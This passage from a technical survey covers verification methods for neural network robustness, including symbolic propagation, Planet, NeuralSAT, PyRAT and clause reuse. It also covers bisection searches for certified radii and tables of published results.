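If a neuron's range does not cross zero, its phase is the same throughout the region, so the solver can replace the choice between two phases with a single equation. At ε = 0.45, both neurons of the small network range over [0.1, 1.9], so both are active. The solver has no cases to split and only has to solve a linear program, which gives a minimum margin of 0.6. Interval arithmetic is enough to fix these phases, even though its own lower bound on the margin is −0.3. At ε = 0.7, both neurons range over [−0.4, 2.4], so the bounds fix neither phase.

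Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to Reluplex in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*. Their tool, DeepSymbol, gives each input a symbol and writes each neuron as a linear expression in these symbols. What happens at a ReLU depends on its range:

- An active neuron keeps its input's expression.
- An inactive neuron becomes zero.
- An unstable neuron gets a new symbol, which ranges from zero to the neuron's upper bound.

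This is close to affine arithmetic, and for an unstable neuron it has the same effect as the affine ReLU rule with slope zero. The new symbol has no link to the inputs. On the small network, the method gives the exact margin at ε = 0.45, but at ε = 0.7 its lower bound is −0.9, the same as with intervals. It works best at small radii, where Yang and colleagues found that a large share of neurons stay in one phase.

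DeepSymbol passes its neuron ranges to Reluplex before the search begins. In the paper's tests, this cut Reluplex's total running time from 9.16 hours to 1.41 hours, although one case took longer. The ranges in that comparison came from symbolic expressions combined with intervals.

### Using a solver to tighten the bounds

A solver can also tighten the bounds. For networks too large to verify completely, RefineZono uses a solver after a linear layer to find the lowest and highest values that selected neurons can reach. The narrower ranges make some neurons stable and reduce the ReLU rule's error for the rest.

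In the paper's example, the network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and affine arithmetic alone shows that the correct score is at least 1.65 and the other score is at most 3.6. These bounds do not prove robustness, so a MILP solver tightens the lower bounds of the two neurons in the second layer, raising one from 0.5 to 1 and the other from −1.5 to −1. Linear programming then refines the bounds further, showing that the correct score is at least 3.25 and the other is at most 3, which proves robustness.

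Exact solving takes longer in later layers, because each problem includes all the layers before it. On the fully connected MNIST networks, RefineZono therefore uses MILP for layers 2 to 4 and the triangle relaxation afterwards. It limits each problem to about a second. The result is sound even if the solver runs out of time, because a MILP solver maintains valid bounds while it works. RefineZono first refines neurons with wide ranges and large outgoing weights. When Singh and colleagues reversed this order on one network, the verifier took about as long but could no longer prove robustness for two of the images it had previously verified.

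The table shows the percentage of correctly classified images that each method proved robust.

| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | RefineZono's time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 610 neurons | 0.02 | 31% | 47% | 67% | 194 s |
| MNIST, 1,810 neurons | 0.015 | 12% | 30% | 38% | 826 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 neurons | 0.12 | 7% | 13% | 21% | 748 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 neurons, trained for robustness | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 80% | 193 s |
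| CIFAR-10, 610 neurons | 0.0012 | 31% | 46% | 46% | 765 s |

DeepZ took at most seven seconds per image on these networks. RefineZono gained little on the network trained for robustness, because the bounds were already tight there. On the CIFAR-10 network, it did no better than DeepPoly, which took less than a second.

### Adding the property to the bounds

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) places a relaxation inside the search. Its verifier, Planet, starts with ranges from interval arithmetic and encloses each ReLU in a triangle. Planet then uses linear programming to find each neuron's lowest and highest values. These linear programs include the negated property, so the new ranges cover only inputs that could still be counterexamples. Planet can repeat this step, since tighter ranges give smaller triangles.

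On the small network at ε = 0.7, this proves robustness without any case split. A counterexample needs a2 − a1 ≥ 1.5, and since a1 is never negative, a2 must be at least 1.5. The chord gives a2 ≤ (6/7)·(h2 + 0.4), so h2 must be at least 1.35. The second neuron is therefore active in every possible counterexample, and a2 = h2. But a1 ≥ h1, so

a2 − a1 ≤ h2 − h1 = −2·x2 ≤ 1.4,

which is a contradiction. The same argument works for every ε below 0.75. Relaxations that treat each ReLU separately could not get past 0.683 when they used neuron ranges for the whole input region. Planet gets past this limit because it uses ranges for the possible counterexamples only.

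When tighter ranges do not settle the problem, Planet searches over phases with a SAT solver. Before each new split, it checks whether the linear constraints still have a solution. If they do not, it looks for the phases responsible by a method called elastic filtering:

1. Give each neuron whose phase is fixed a slack variable, which measures how far its phase constraints may be broken.
2. Minimise a weighted sum of the slack variables.
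3. Set the largest slack variable to zero, so that this neuron must obey its phase.
4. Repeat until the constraints have no solution.

The neurons whose slack is now zero are enough to cause the contradiction, so the conflict clause only needs to include those neurons. Planet also infers further phases from those already fixed. It handles max-pooling layers directly by treating the choice of the largest input as the neuron's phase.

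Ehlers tested Planet on collision avoidance and handwritten digits, and reported much shorter verification times than with general-purpose solvers. Adding Planet's triangle relaxations to an ordinary SMT solver's formula also made that solver faster. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) notes that Planet's relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that Planet has no rule for choosing which neuron to split first. Planet also does not try to find a counterexample early, unlike Reluplex, which does so through its repairs.

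CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, uses the property in a similar way with zonotopes. As Ladner and colleagues describe, it repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs. On the small network at ε = 0.7, a calculation of this kind proves robustness in three passes:

1. The affine form for the margin can be zero or negative only if x2 is at most −0.675. The verifier discards the rest of the square.
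2. In the remaining strip, h2 is at least 0.975, so the second neuron is active. The new form for the margin can be zero or negative only if x1, which ranges from 0.3 to 1.7, is at least about 1.056.
3. Now h1 is at least 0.356, so the first neuron is active too. The margin is 1.5 + 2·x2, which is at least 0.1.

### Recomputing the bounds after each split

Fixing one neuron's phase often restricts the others. Suppose the verifier assumes that the first neuron of the small network is inactive at ε = 0.7, so that h1 ≤ 0. Adding h1 to h2 can then only lower it, and subtracting h1 can only raise it:

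- h2 ≥ h2 + h1 = 2 + 1.4·e1 ≥ 0.6
- h2 ≤ h2 − h1 = −1.4·e2 ≤ 1.4

The second neuron must therefore be active, and the margin, 1.5 − h2, is at least 0.1. If the first neuron is active instead, h2 can still take any value from −0.4 to 2.4, so the verifier also splits on the second neuron, which makes three cases in total rather than four.

The saving depends on keeping the constraint h1 ≤ 0. A plain affine form cannot represent it, because its noise symbols can take any values between −1 and 1. Without the constraint, setting a1 to zero leaves h2 in [−0.4, 2.4] and gives a lower bound of −0.9 on the margin, which is worse than the bound of −0.043 before the split.

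The order of splits also affects how many cases the verifier must check. If it splits on the second neuron first, two cases are enough, because neither contradiction then depends on the first neuron's phase.

### NeuralSAT: bounds inside DPLL(T)

NeuralSAT builds this step into the DPLL(T) search. It checks each partial combination of phases by computing bounds for the network with those phases fixed, rather than relying only on a linear solver. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, it records a conflict clause and backtracks as usual. Otherwise, it fixes the phase of every neuron whose range no longer crosses zero and continues the search.

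In the small network, making the first neuron inactive leads NeuralSAT to fix the second as active, so neither neuron is unstable after the case split.

The bounds are separate upper and lower lines, as in DeepPoly, rather than affine forms. Ladner and colleagues add that NeuralSAT uses Gurobi for linear programming and needs no tuning for different benchmarks. The gain that Duong and colleagues reported came from clause learning and restarts, so it does not measure the benefit of the bounds.

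### PyRAT: splitting without an SMT solver

PyRAT combines affine forms with branch and bound. It keeps a list of unsolved subproblems, analyses them one at a time, and removes those that the bounds prove safe. If the result is inconclusive, PyRAT divides the subproblem and adds the parts to the list. Its basic algorithm does not learn conflict clauses, so it does not use a contradiction found in one branch to rule out cases in another.

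PyRAT can split either the input region or the phases of ReLUs. To split the input region, it divides the range of one input into equal parts, preferring inputs with a wide range and a large coefficient in the affine forms of the outputs. Durand (2025) developed this rule in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*. In that work's example of a small network, analysing the whole input region gives an output range of [0, 22], and analysing its two halves separately narrows the range to [2, 20].

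In the small network at ε = 0.7, the margin's coefficient is zero for e1 and 1.2 for e2, so the rule splits on x2. In the half where x2 is negative, the second neuron becomes stable, but the plain affine bound falls from −0.043 to −0.090. This happens because the first neuron's narrower range changes the slope of its ReLU rule, and the new slope gives a looser bound on this margin. Constrained zonotopes avoid the problem because they include the constraint a1 ≥ h1, and they prove both halves robust.

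PyRAT splits on a ReLU by analysing the network once with the neuron inactive and once with it active. It adds the sign of the neuron's input as a constraint on the noise symbols, then uses the weighted-constraint formula to compute new bounds. For h2 in the example, giving the constraint h1 ≤ 0 a weight of 1 produces exactly the range [0.6, 1.4].

PyRAT chooses the ReLU using a score, which multiplies the ReLU's estimated influence on the output by the effect that fixing its phase would have on the neuron. The score is quick to compute, but Lemesle and colleagues note that it ignores the effect on later ReLUs. The two neurons of the small network get the same score because they have the same range and equally large error terms in the margin, even though starting with the second one leaves one fewer case to check.

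The table compares these methods on 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a time limit of 116 seconds each, and 100 CIFAR-100 problems, with a limit of 100 seconds each. PyRAT found counterexamples for the problems that are neither proved nor undecided.

| Method | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: undecided | CIFAR-100: proved | CIFAR-100: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, no splits | 4 | 169 | 0 | 88 |
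| Constrained zonotopes, no splits | 42 | 131 | 8 | 80 |
| Constrained zonotopes, input splits | 138 | 1 | 8 | 80 |
| Constrained zonotopes, ReLU splits | 83 | 61 | 32 | 56 |

Splitting the range of an input works well on ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs. CIFAR-100 networks have 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of one barely changes the bounds. Splitting on a ReLU works better there because it restricts many inputs at once.

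A smaller test shows the trade-off between precision and speed. The network detects failures in the mooring lines of offshore platforms and has seven inputs and 75 hidden neurons. For the hardest of its four properties, PyRAT with input splits needed 10,113 analyses using plain zonotopes and 2,967 using constrained zonotopes. Constrained zonotopes with ReLU splits needed only 1,067. But a constrained analysis takes about five times as long as a plain one. Over all four properties, plain zonotopes with input splits and constrained zonotopes with ReLU splits both took about 95 seconds.

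### Affine arithmetic decision diagrams

An affine arithmetic decision diagram (AADD) stores the results of splits in a tree. Each branching point has one branch for when an affine form is non-negative and another for when it is negative. Each leaf contains the affine form of a result, which applies only to values of the noise symbols that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf. Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues use AADDs in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations* to verify networks built as analog circuits.

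For the small network at ε = 0.7, the margin's tree branches first on h1 and then, where h1 is non-negative, on h2, so it has three leaves.

| Conditions on the path | Affine form for the margin | Lowest value without the conditions | Lowest value with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0 | 1.5 + 1.4·e2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| h1 ≥ 0 and h2 < 0 | 2.5 + 0.7·e1 + 0.7·e2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| h1 < 0 | 0.5 − 0.7·e1 + 0.7·e2 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

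The fourth combination disappears because h1 and h2 cannot both be negative.

Every leaf is exact, so an AADD adds no error for ReLUs. However, finding the lowest value at a leaf can require a linear program, and in the worst case the number of leaves grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### Solve, test and refine

A verifier can also begin with a simplified problem that allows everything the real network can do and more. If the simplified problem has no counterexample, neither does the network. If it has one, the verifier runs the real network on that input. If the real network handles the input correctly, the counterexample is false and the simplification is too coarse, so the verifier refines it and tries again. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces this method to software verification, where Microsoft used it to check Windows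 device drivers.

Pulina and Tacchella (2010) applied the method to neural networks in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced each sigmoid with simpler constraints that contain its curve and passed the result to the solver HySAT. For example, a constraint might allow any output from 0.5 to 0.731 for inputs between 0 and 1. A refinement could halve the input range and allow outputs from 0.5 to 0.622 in the lower half and from 0.622 to 0.731 in the upper half. They also used false counterexamples to correct the network's faults automatically. According to Ehlers, their networks had only six nodes, while Katz and colleagues put the limit at 20 hidden neurons.

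In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2020) instead make the network smaller. Their method applies to properties that require an output never to exceed a threshold. It merges neurons so that the smaller network's output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output never exceeds the threshold, neither does the original's.

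The method can safely merge only neurons that affect the output in the same direction. It therefore first splits neurons into copies, so that each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign and increasing its value always moves the output in the same direction. This can quadruple the network's size. The method then merges neurons that match in both sign and direction. When increasing their values raises the output, the merged neuron takes the largest of their incoming weights and the sum of their outgoing weights.

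In the paper's example, three neurons have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), and the merged neuron has (4, −1). For the input (1, 0), the original neurons return 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron returns 4. If (1, 0) is a false counterexample, the method separates the first neuron from the others, because merging changed its output the most. This refinement always ends, since undoing every merge restores a network equivalent to the original.

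Elboher and colleagues tested the method with Marabou on 90 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 20 hours each. Marabou solved 35 alone and 58 with merging. On problems that both solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. Merging as many neurons as possible at the start almost always worked better than stopping earlier to preserve accuracy, even though it could require more refinements. The final networks had about 269 nodes on average, compared with 310 originally.

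### Polynomial constraints

Most neural network verifiers accept only linear constraints, but safety rules for vehicles often contain polynomials. A car's braking distance, for example, grows with the square of its speed. Mosaic, which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer present in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, handles such rules by combining linear approximation with SMT solving:

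1. It encloses each polynomial constraint between linear ones.
2. It uses a variant of DPLL(T) to divide the inputs into regions, and groups all the unsafe outputs for each region into one problem.
3. It gives each problem to a verifier that handles linear constraints. This verifier returns every region of possible counterexamples in which the network follows a single linear formula.
4. It uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether each of these regions contains a violation of the original polynomial constraint.

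The SMT formula in the last step stays small because one linear formula replaces the whole network, leaving only the network's inputs as unknowns. Grouping the outputs also reduces the number of separate problems to solve. In an aircraft collision-avoidance study, a simple expansion of the safety rule could have produced up to 39 trillion problems, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

That study checked eight networks with 270 ReLUs each, one for each previous instruction to the pilot, for encounters with an aircraft in level flight. Mosaic proved two of the networks safe in about 20 minutes each and found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples in each of the others. For one of the safe networks, the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples, and the proof succeeded only because Z3 ruled them out.

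### Literal combinations and close relatives

Each of these systems, as tested, replaces ordinary affine forms, the SMT solver, or both with a related method.

| System | Source of bounds or simplification | Exact search |
|---|---|---|
| Pulina and Tacchella | Simpler constraints around each sigmoid | SMT solver |
| Planet | Intervals and triangle relaxation | SAT solver with linear programming, as in SMT |
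| DeepSymbol with Reluplex | Symbolic expressions with intervals | SMT solver |
| RefineZono | Affine forms | Integer and linear programming |
| Elboher and colleagues | Merged neurons | SMT-based verifier |
| NeuralSAT | Separate upper and lower lines | DPLL(T), as in SMT |
| PyRAT | Affine forms, with or without constraints | Branch and bound |
| AADDs | Affine forms with branch conditions | Decision tree |
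| Mosaic | Linear approximation of the property | DPLL(T) variant, linear verifier and SMT solver |

DeepSymbol comes closest to combining affine arithmetic with an SMT solver. Its symbolic expressions can run on top of zonotopes instead of intervals, and passing the resulting ranges to Reluplex would combine the two directly.

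## How is the largest certified radius around an input found?

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) explains that a verifier either certifies a given perturbation radius or doesn't, so finding a large certified radius takes several runs. The usual method is bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint between a radius the verifier has proved safe and a larger one at which a counterexample exists.

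### Bisection

Each run of the verifier is called a query, and its result changes the search range as follows:

- A proof raises the lower end to the radius tested.
- A counterexample lowers the upper end to the radius tested.
- A timeout moves neither end.

The exact radius always lies between the two ends of the search range. Every proof or counterexample halves the range, so narrowing it from width w to at most δ takes log2(w/δ) queries, rounded up.

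For the small network, affine arithmetic proves robustness at radius 0.683, and the input (1, −0.8) is a counterexample at distance 0.8. An SMT solver can then narrow the range between these two values.

| Query | ε tested | Result | Range for the exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.683 to 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.7415 | Proof | 0.7415 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.771 | Counterexample | 0.7415 to 0.771 |
| 3 | 0.756 | Counterexample | 0.7415 to 0.756 |

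After three queries, the certified radius is 0.7415, while the exact radius is 0.75. Four more queries would narrow the range to less than 0.001. Starting from 0 instead of 0.683 would take ten queries in total instead of seven, so the affine proof saves three runs of the solver.

A counterexample can lower the upper end further if it lies inside the radius tested. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the counterexample's distance from the original input as the new upper end. In the second query above, the solver might return (1, −0.76), which would lower the upper end to 0.76 instead of 0.771.

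If no proof or counterexample is available yet, the search can begin by testing both ends of the range. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which proves that changes to a network remove or preserve a skill, first tests a radius of zero and the largest radius of interest. If the proof fails at zero or succeeds at the maximum, no further search is needed.

When radii vary by orders of magnitude, bisection works better on a logarithmic scale. For example, 12 halvings of the range from 0.0001 to 1 on a logarithmic scale determine a radius to within about 0.2 per cent of its value. On a linear scale, 12 halvings leave a range 0.00024 wide, more than twice the smallest radius.

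### Timeouts

A timeout at the midpoint does not show which half of the range contains the exact radius, so Elsaleh and colleagues keep both ends and try other points, first a quarter of the way up the range, then three quarters, then an eighth, and so on. If the first query on the small network timed out at 0.7415, the next would test about 0.712 and the one after that about 0.771. Queries far from the exact radius are often easier, and any proof or counterexample shrinks the range. If the total time runs out before the search finishes, it returns the current range.

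In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) searched 200 possible radii, from 0.001 to 0.399, for up to 100 training images on each of 12 MNIST networks. Bisection should need at most eight queries per image, but it took 12.7 on average and 74 in the worst case, because some queries ran out of time or memory before returning an answer.

They also tested several radii in parallel. With two queries, the search divides the range into three parts and tests both dividing points. A proof at the larger radius or a counterexample at the smaller one makes the other query unnecessary. The table gives averages per image. Each query had a limit of one hour of processor time.

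| Queries in parallel | Number of queries | Elapsed time | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 11.8 | 1.9 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 4 | 18.3 | 1.5 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 8 | 28.5 | 1.2 hours | 7.6 hours |
| 16 | 22.5 | 1.6 hours | 4.3 hours |

Running eight queries at once more than halved the waiting time but used nearly three times as much processor time. Bosman and colleagues ran two at once in their main experiments, where unanswered queries widened the final range in 61 of 2,301 searches across training and test images.

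### Finding the radius without bisection

A solver can also treat the radius as an unknown and search for the closest counterexample directly. For the small network, every counterexample has the second neuron active and x2 at or below −0.75, so the smallest distance is 0.75. This method finds the exact radius in one run, but it has to solve an optimisation problem instead of answering a yes-or-no question. Bosman and colleagues describe MarabouOpt, a version of Marabou that works this way, but prefer bisection because it can use any verifier.

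*QVIP* (2022) offers both methods for quantized networks, which store numbers with only a few bits. According to the paper, bisection can find the exact maximum only when the possible radii are fixed-point values, meaning multiples of a smallest step. For example, if the radius must be a whole number of brightness levels from 0 to 255, eight queries are enough to find the largest robust radius.

Incomplete verifiers offer another shortcut because they return a lower bound on the margin, and the size of this bound helps predict the ε at which it reaches zero. On the small network, the affine bound is 0.217 at ε = 0.6 and −0.043 at ε = 0.7. A straight line between these points crosses zero at about 0.6835, close to the bound's actual zero at 0.6830. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) uses a more careful version of this method, applying Brent's root-finding algorithm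 to interval bounds. The algorithm usually needs two to four iterations, which is fast enough to compute a radius for every image during training.

### When a larger radius is easier to prove

If a network is robust at one radius, it is also robust at every smaller radius, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. A valid certificate holds regardless of how the search found it. Bisection also assumes that a failure at one radius rules out every larger radius. A counterexample does rule them out, but an incomplete verifier can fail to certify one radius and still certify a larger one.

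Interval arithmetic does not have this problem. Nurlanov and colleagues prove that its lower bound on the margin changes continuously and never rises as ε grows, so if it fails at some radius, it also fails at every larger one. The bound never rises because a larger input box gives intervals that contain those of the smaller box after every linear layer, and activation functions such as ReLU and sigmoid preserve this containment.

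The same is not true of affine arithmetic in general. On the small network, the affine bound for ε above 0.5 is 1 − 2ε + 1/(4ε), which falls steadily. But consider a network with one input x and scores

- y1 = ReLU(x) + 0.02
- y2 = 0.75·x

where a shortcut carries x past the ReLU. At x = 1, the network outputs class 1. The margin, ReLU(x) − 0.75·x + 0.02, is at least 0.02 for every x, so the answer never changes. The affine ReLU rule gives these bounds:

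| ε | Range of x | Slope λ | Affine lower bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] | 1 (stable) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | [−0.5, 2.5] | 0.833 | −0.022 | 0.02 |
| 2 | [−1, 3] | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | [−2, 4] | 0.667 | −0.313 | 0.02 |

The proof succeeds at ε = 2 but fails at ε = 1.5. At ε = 2, the slope of the ReLU rule is exactly 0.75, so x cancels from the margin. At ε = 1.5, the slope is steeper and x cancels only partly. The parallelogram for the smaller range is not contained in the one for the larger range, so shrinking the region can add false points as well as remove them.

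The result of bisection then depends on the starting interval. A search between 0 and 3 first tests 1.5, where certification fails, and settles near 1.10. A search between 0 and 4 first tests 2, where certification succeeds, and settles near 2.05. Both are valid certified radii, but the first search misses the larger one.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses bisection, starting between 0 and 0.01 and lowering the upper end whenever the verifier fails to prove the midpoint. The result may not be the largest radius the verifier could prove, because the verifier can fail at one radius and succeed at a larger one. Testing a few larger radii afterwards can therefore reveal a better certificate. Triangle relaxations avoid such failures if the verifier solves them exactly, because the triangle for a smaller range always lies inside the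 triangle for a larger one.

### Reusing conflict clauses from larger radii

The queries in a bisection differ only in ε, yet verifiers usually solve each one from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues changed Marabou to keep the conflict clauses it learns and reuse them in later queries.

A clause learned at one radius remains valid at every smaller radius. It rules out a certain combination of phases for any counterexample in the region, and the smaller region lies inside the larger one. Elsaleh and colleagues prove more generally that clauses learned in one query remain valid in any later query about the same network whose allowed inputs and unsafe outputs are subsets of those in the earlier query.

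A clause proved at one radius may be false at a larger one, as the small network shows. At ε = 0.7415, as at 0.7, two clauses prove robustness. One states that no counterexample has the second neuron active, and the other that none has it inactive. At ε = 0.771, the first clause is false because the input (1, −0.771) changes the answer with the second neuron active. Reusing both clauses at this radius would produce a false proof of robustness.

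Each query can therefore reuse clauses only from earlier queries at larger radii. In the bisection of the small network, the query at 0.756 can use clauses from the query at 0.771 but not from the one at 0.7415. The earlier query doesn't have to end in a proof, because a search that finds a counterexample or times out may already have ruled out many combinations of phases.

At the start of a query, Marabou loads the inherited clauses into the SAT solver CaDiCaL. After each case split, Marabou first computes bounds as usual. If the bounds do not settle the case, it passes the phases fixed so far to CaDiCaL, which checks them against the clauses. If the phases violate a clause, Marabou can drop the case. Otherwise, the clauses may force the phases of other neurons.

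Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on a fully connected MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons. They searched for the largest certified radius around each of 1,000 test images, to a precision of 0.001.

| | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per image | 315.6 s | 233.5 s |
| Radii found within the time limit | 160 | 185 |

Reusing clauses made the search 1.35 times as fast on average, but more than 800 images still had no radius at the required precision. Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but the inherited clauses ruled out a case or fixed a phase only about eight times. This may be partly because Marabou records every phase fixed before a contradiction, including irrelevant ones. Shorter clauses would apply more often, but finding them takes extra analysis, which Elsaleh and colleagues leave for future work.

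The gain from reusing clauses was larger when Marabou divided the input region of a hard problem into smaller parts. Each part lies inside the region it came from, so Marabou can reuse every clause it learned there. On 491 problems from a spacecraft docking study, reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. Marabou also solved all 491 problems with reuse, two more than with the original method. In a third test, Marabou searched for small sets of pixels that determine a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Reuse reduced the average size of these sets only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although Marabou usually found small sets sooner with it.

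### Locating the verdict boundary

Answering each query faster also speeds up the search. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for branch and bound at a fixed ε in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. As a verifier fixes more phases along one branch, its lower bound on the margin usually rises until the remaining problem is provably safe. They call the number of splits at which this happens the verdict boundary.

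Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound after every split. Ren and colleagues instead fix several phases at once, and they use two methods to choose how many:

- Exponential search tests the branch after 1, 2, 4, 8 and more splits until a proof succeeds, then uses bisection to find the boundary. If the boundary is at 11 splits, this takes nine bounds instead of 12, counting the one before any split.
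- The gradient-based method estimates the boundary from how fast the bound is rising. If the bound is −1 before any split and −0.6 after four, it has risen by 0.1 per split, so the next test is at ten splits.

The verifier must still check the opposite phase of every neuron it fixed on the way to the boundary. Stopping at the boundary rather than beyond it avoids adding more of these cases.

Ren and colleagues compared both methods with α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to α-CROWN and won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2024. They used 500 problems on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The gradient-based method reduced the average time by 17 to 29 per cent, depending on the network. It was 44.7 per cent shorter in the best case and 16.7 per cent longer in the worst, because the method's estimate overshot the boundary. The method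 proved 373 problems robust, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN. Exponential search reduced the time by only about 4 per cent on most of the networks.

Both methods work best if the bound rises with every split, but α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes after each split and its bound sometimes falls. On an MNIST network with four hidden layers, the bound fell at least once along 28 per cent of branches, compared with at most 3 per cent on the other four networks. Most of the falls were small and temporary. They can slow the search but cannot make a proof unsound, because the verifier still requires a positive bound for every case.

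These methods make each query in a radius search faster but do not reduce the number of queries. The reported savings are for single queries, so they do not show how much time a whole bisection would save.

### Radius per input and certified accuracy

Many studies use one fixed ε instead of searching for a radius. They run the verifier once per test image and report certified accuracy, the share of images that are classified correctly and proved robust at that ε. This takes far less computation than a full search, but it does not show how far each image is from failure.

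Suppose two networks classify the same four images correctly and have these certified radii:

| | Radii of the four images | Average radius | Certified accuracy at 0.05 | Certified accuracy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.09 | 100% | 0% |
| Network B | 0.01, 0.01, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.09 | 50% | 50% |

Network A looks better at ε = 0.05 and worse at ε = 0.1. Bosman and colleagues criticise certified accuracy because the ranking of networks can change with ε in this way, and because someone must choose an acceptable ε in advance. They recommend comparing the whole distribution of radii instead.

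The average radius hides other differences. Both networks here have the same average, although network B might misclassify two of the images after a tiny change. If the radius of a misclassified image counts as zero, the average radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, and curves of very different shapes can have the same area. Bosman and colleagues found that the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution for 11 of their 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks. In such a distribution, a few large values pull the average above the typical radius.

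Nurlanov and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with two methods, capped each certified radius at 8.8/255, and counted the radius as zero for misclassified images. Both networks had an average certified radius of about 41.2 per cent of the cap, but one classified 48.9 per cent of images correctly and the other 64.6 per cent. The less accurate network therefore had a larger average radius on the images it classified correctly.

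Both measures also depend on the verifier. Nurlanov and colleagues computed their radii with interval arithmetic, and the average for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 91.8 per cent accuracy was 0.0002 per cent of the cap. Interval bounds are so loose on ordinary networks that this figure is a poor guide to the exact radii. A timeout also lowers certified accuracy, because the image counts as unproved. A radius search that times out can still report the lower and upper bounds it reached, which show how much remains unknown.

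## How large are the certified radii, and on what size of network?

Verifiers can prove most test images of handwritten digits robust at ε = 0.1, on networks with tens of thousands of neurons. For small colour photographs, they can prove about two thirds of test images robust at ε = 2/255 (0.008) and about one third at 8/255 (0.031). These figures hold only for networks whose training made them easy to verify. Without such training, a verifier may prove almost no images robust at the same radius, even on a network of the same design.

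### Results from 2017 to 2026

The table runs from the local robustness tests of Reluplex to the networks of 2026. The DeepZ rows come from Singh and colleagues, who used the first 100 test images of each dataset. The α,β-CROWN rows come from Ladner and colleagues. The rows for OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, come from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026). CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network that most studies of this kind now use. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

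| Verifier | Network | Data | Training | ε | Grey levels | Proved | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, 2017 | 300 neurons | ACAS Xu | Ordinary | 0.1 | Not an image | 3 of 5 inputs | Up to 4 hours |
| DeepZ, 2018 | 3,010 neurons | MNIST | Adversarial examples | 0.04 | 10 | 95% | 22 s or less |
| DeepZ, 2018 | 34,688 neurons | MNIST | For certification | 0.1 | 25 | 97% | 5 s |
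| DeepZ, 2018 | 34,688 neurons | MNIST | For certification | 0.3 | 76 | 37% | 17 s |
| DeepZ, 2018 | 88,500 neurons | MNIST | For certification | 0.1 | 25 | 97% | 133 s |
| DeepZ, 2018 | 62,464 neurons | CIFAR-10 | For certification | 0.006 | 1.5 | 50% | 39 s |
| DeepPoly, 2019 | 34,688 neurons | MNIST | For certification | 0.1 | 25 | 97% | 50 s |
| OVAL, 2026 | CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | Adversarial examples | 0.008 | 2 | 1.2% | Limit of 600 s |
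| α,β-CROWN, 2026 | CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | For certification | 0.008 | 2 | 66% | Limit of 1,000 s |
| α,β-CROWN, 2026 | CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | For certification | 0.031 | 8 | 35% | Limit of 1,000 s |
| α,β-CROWN, 2026 | Wide CNN-7 | TinyImageNet | For certification | 0.004 | 1 | 28% | Limit of 1,000 s |
| OVAL, 2026 | CNN-7 | ImageNet at 64 by 64 | For certification | 0.004 | 1 | 14% | Limit of 600 s |

Within about a year of Reluplex, DeepZ analyzed a network with almost 300 times as many neurons as those Reluplex was tested on, taking about two minutes per image, though unlike Reluplex it is incomplete. Complete verifiers have also improved since then. In the 2026 competition, three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within 116 seconds each, including a property that Reluplex did not resolve for four of the 45 networks.

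### The radii in grey levels

A digital image stores each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so multiplying ε by 255 gives the largest allowed change in grey levels. At ε = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel with value 128 can take any value from 103 to 153. At ε = 0.3, a black pixel can rise to 76 and a white one can fall to 179, so a white digit still stands out from a black background. At ε = 0.5, an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust at that radius on images from two different classes.

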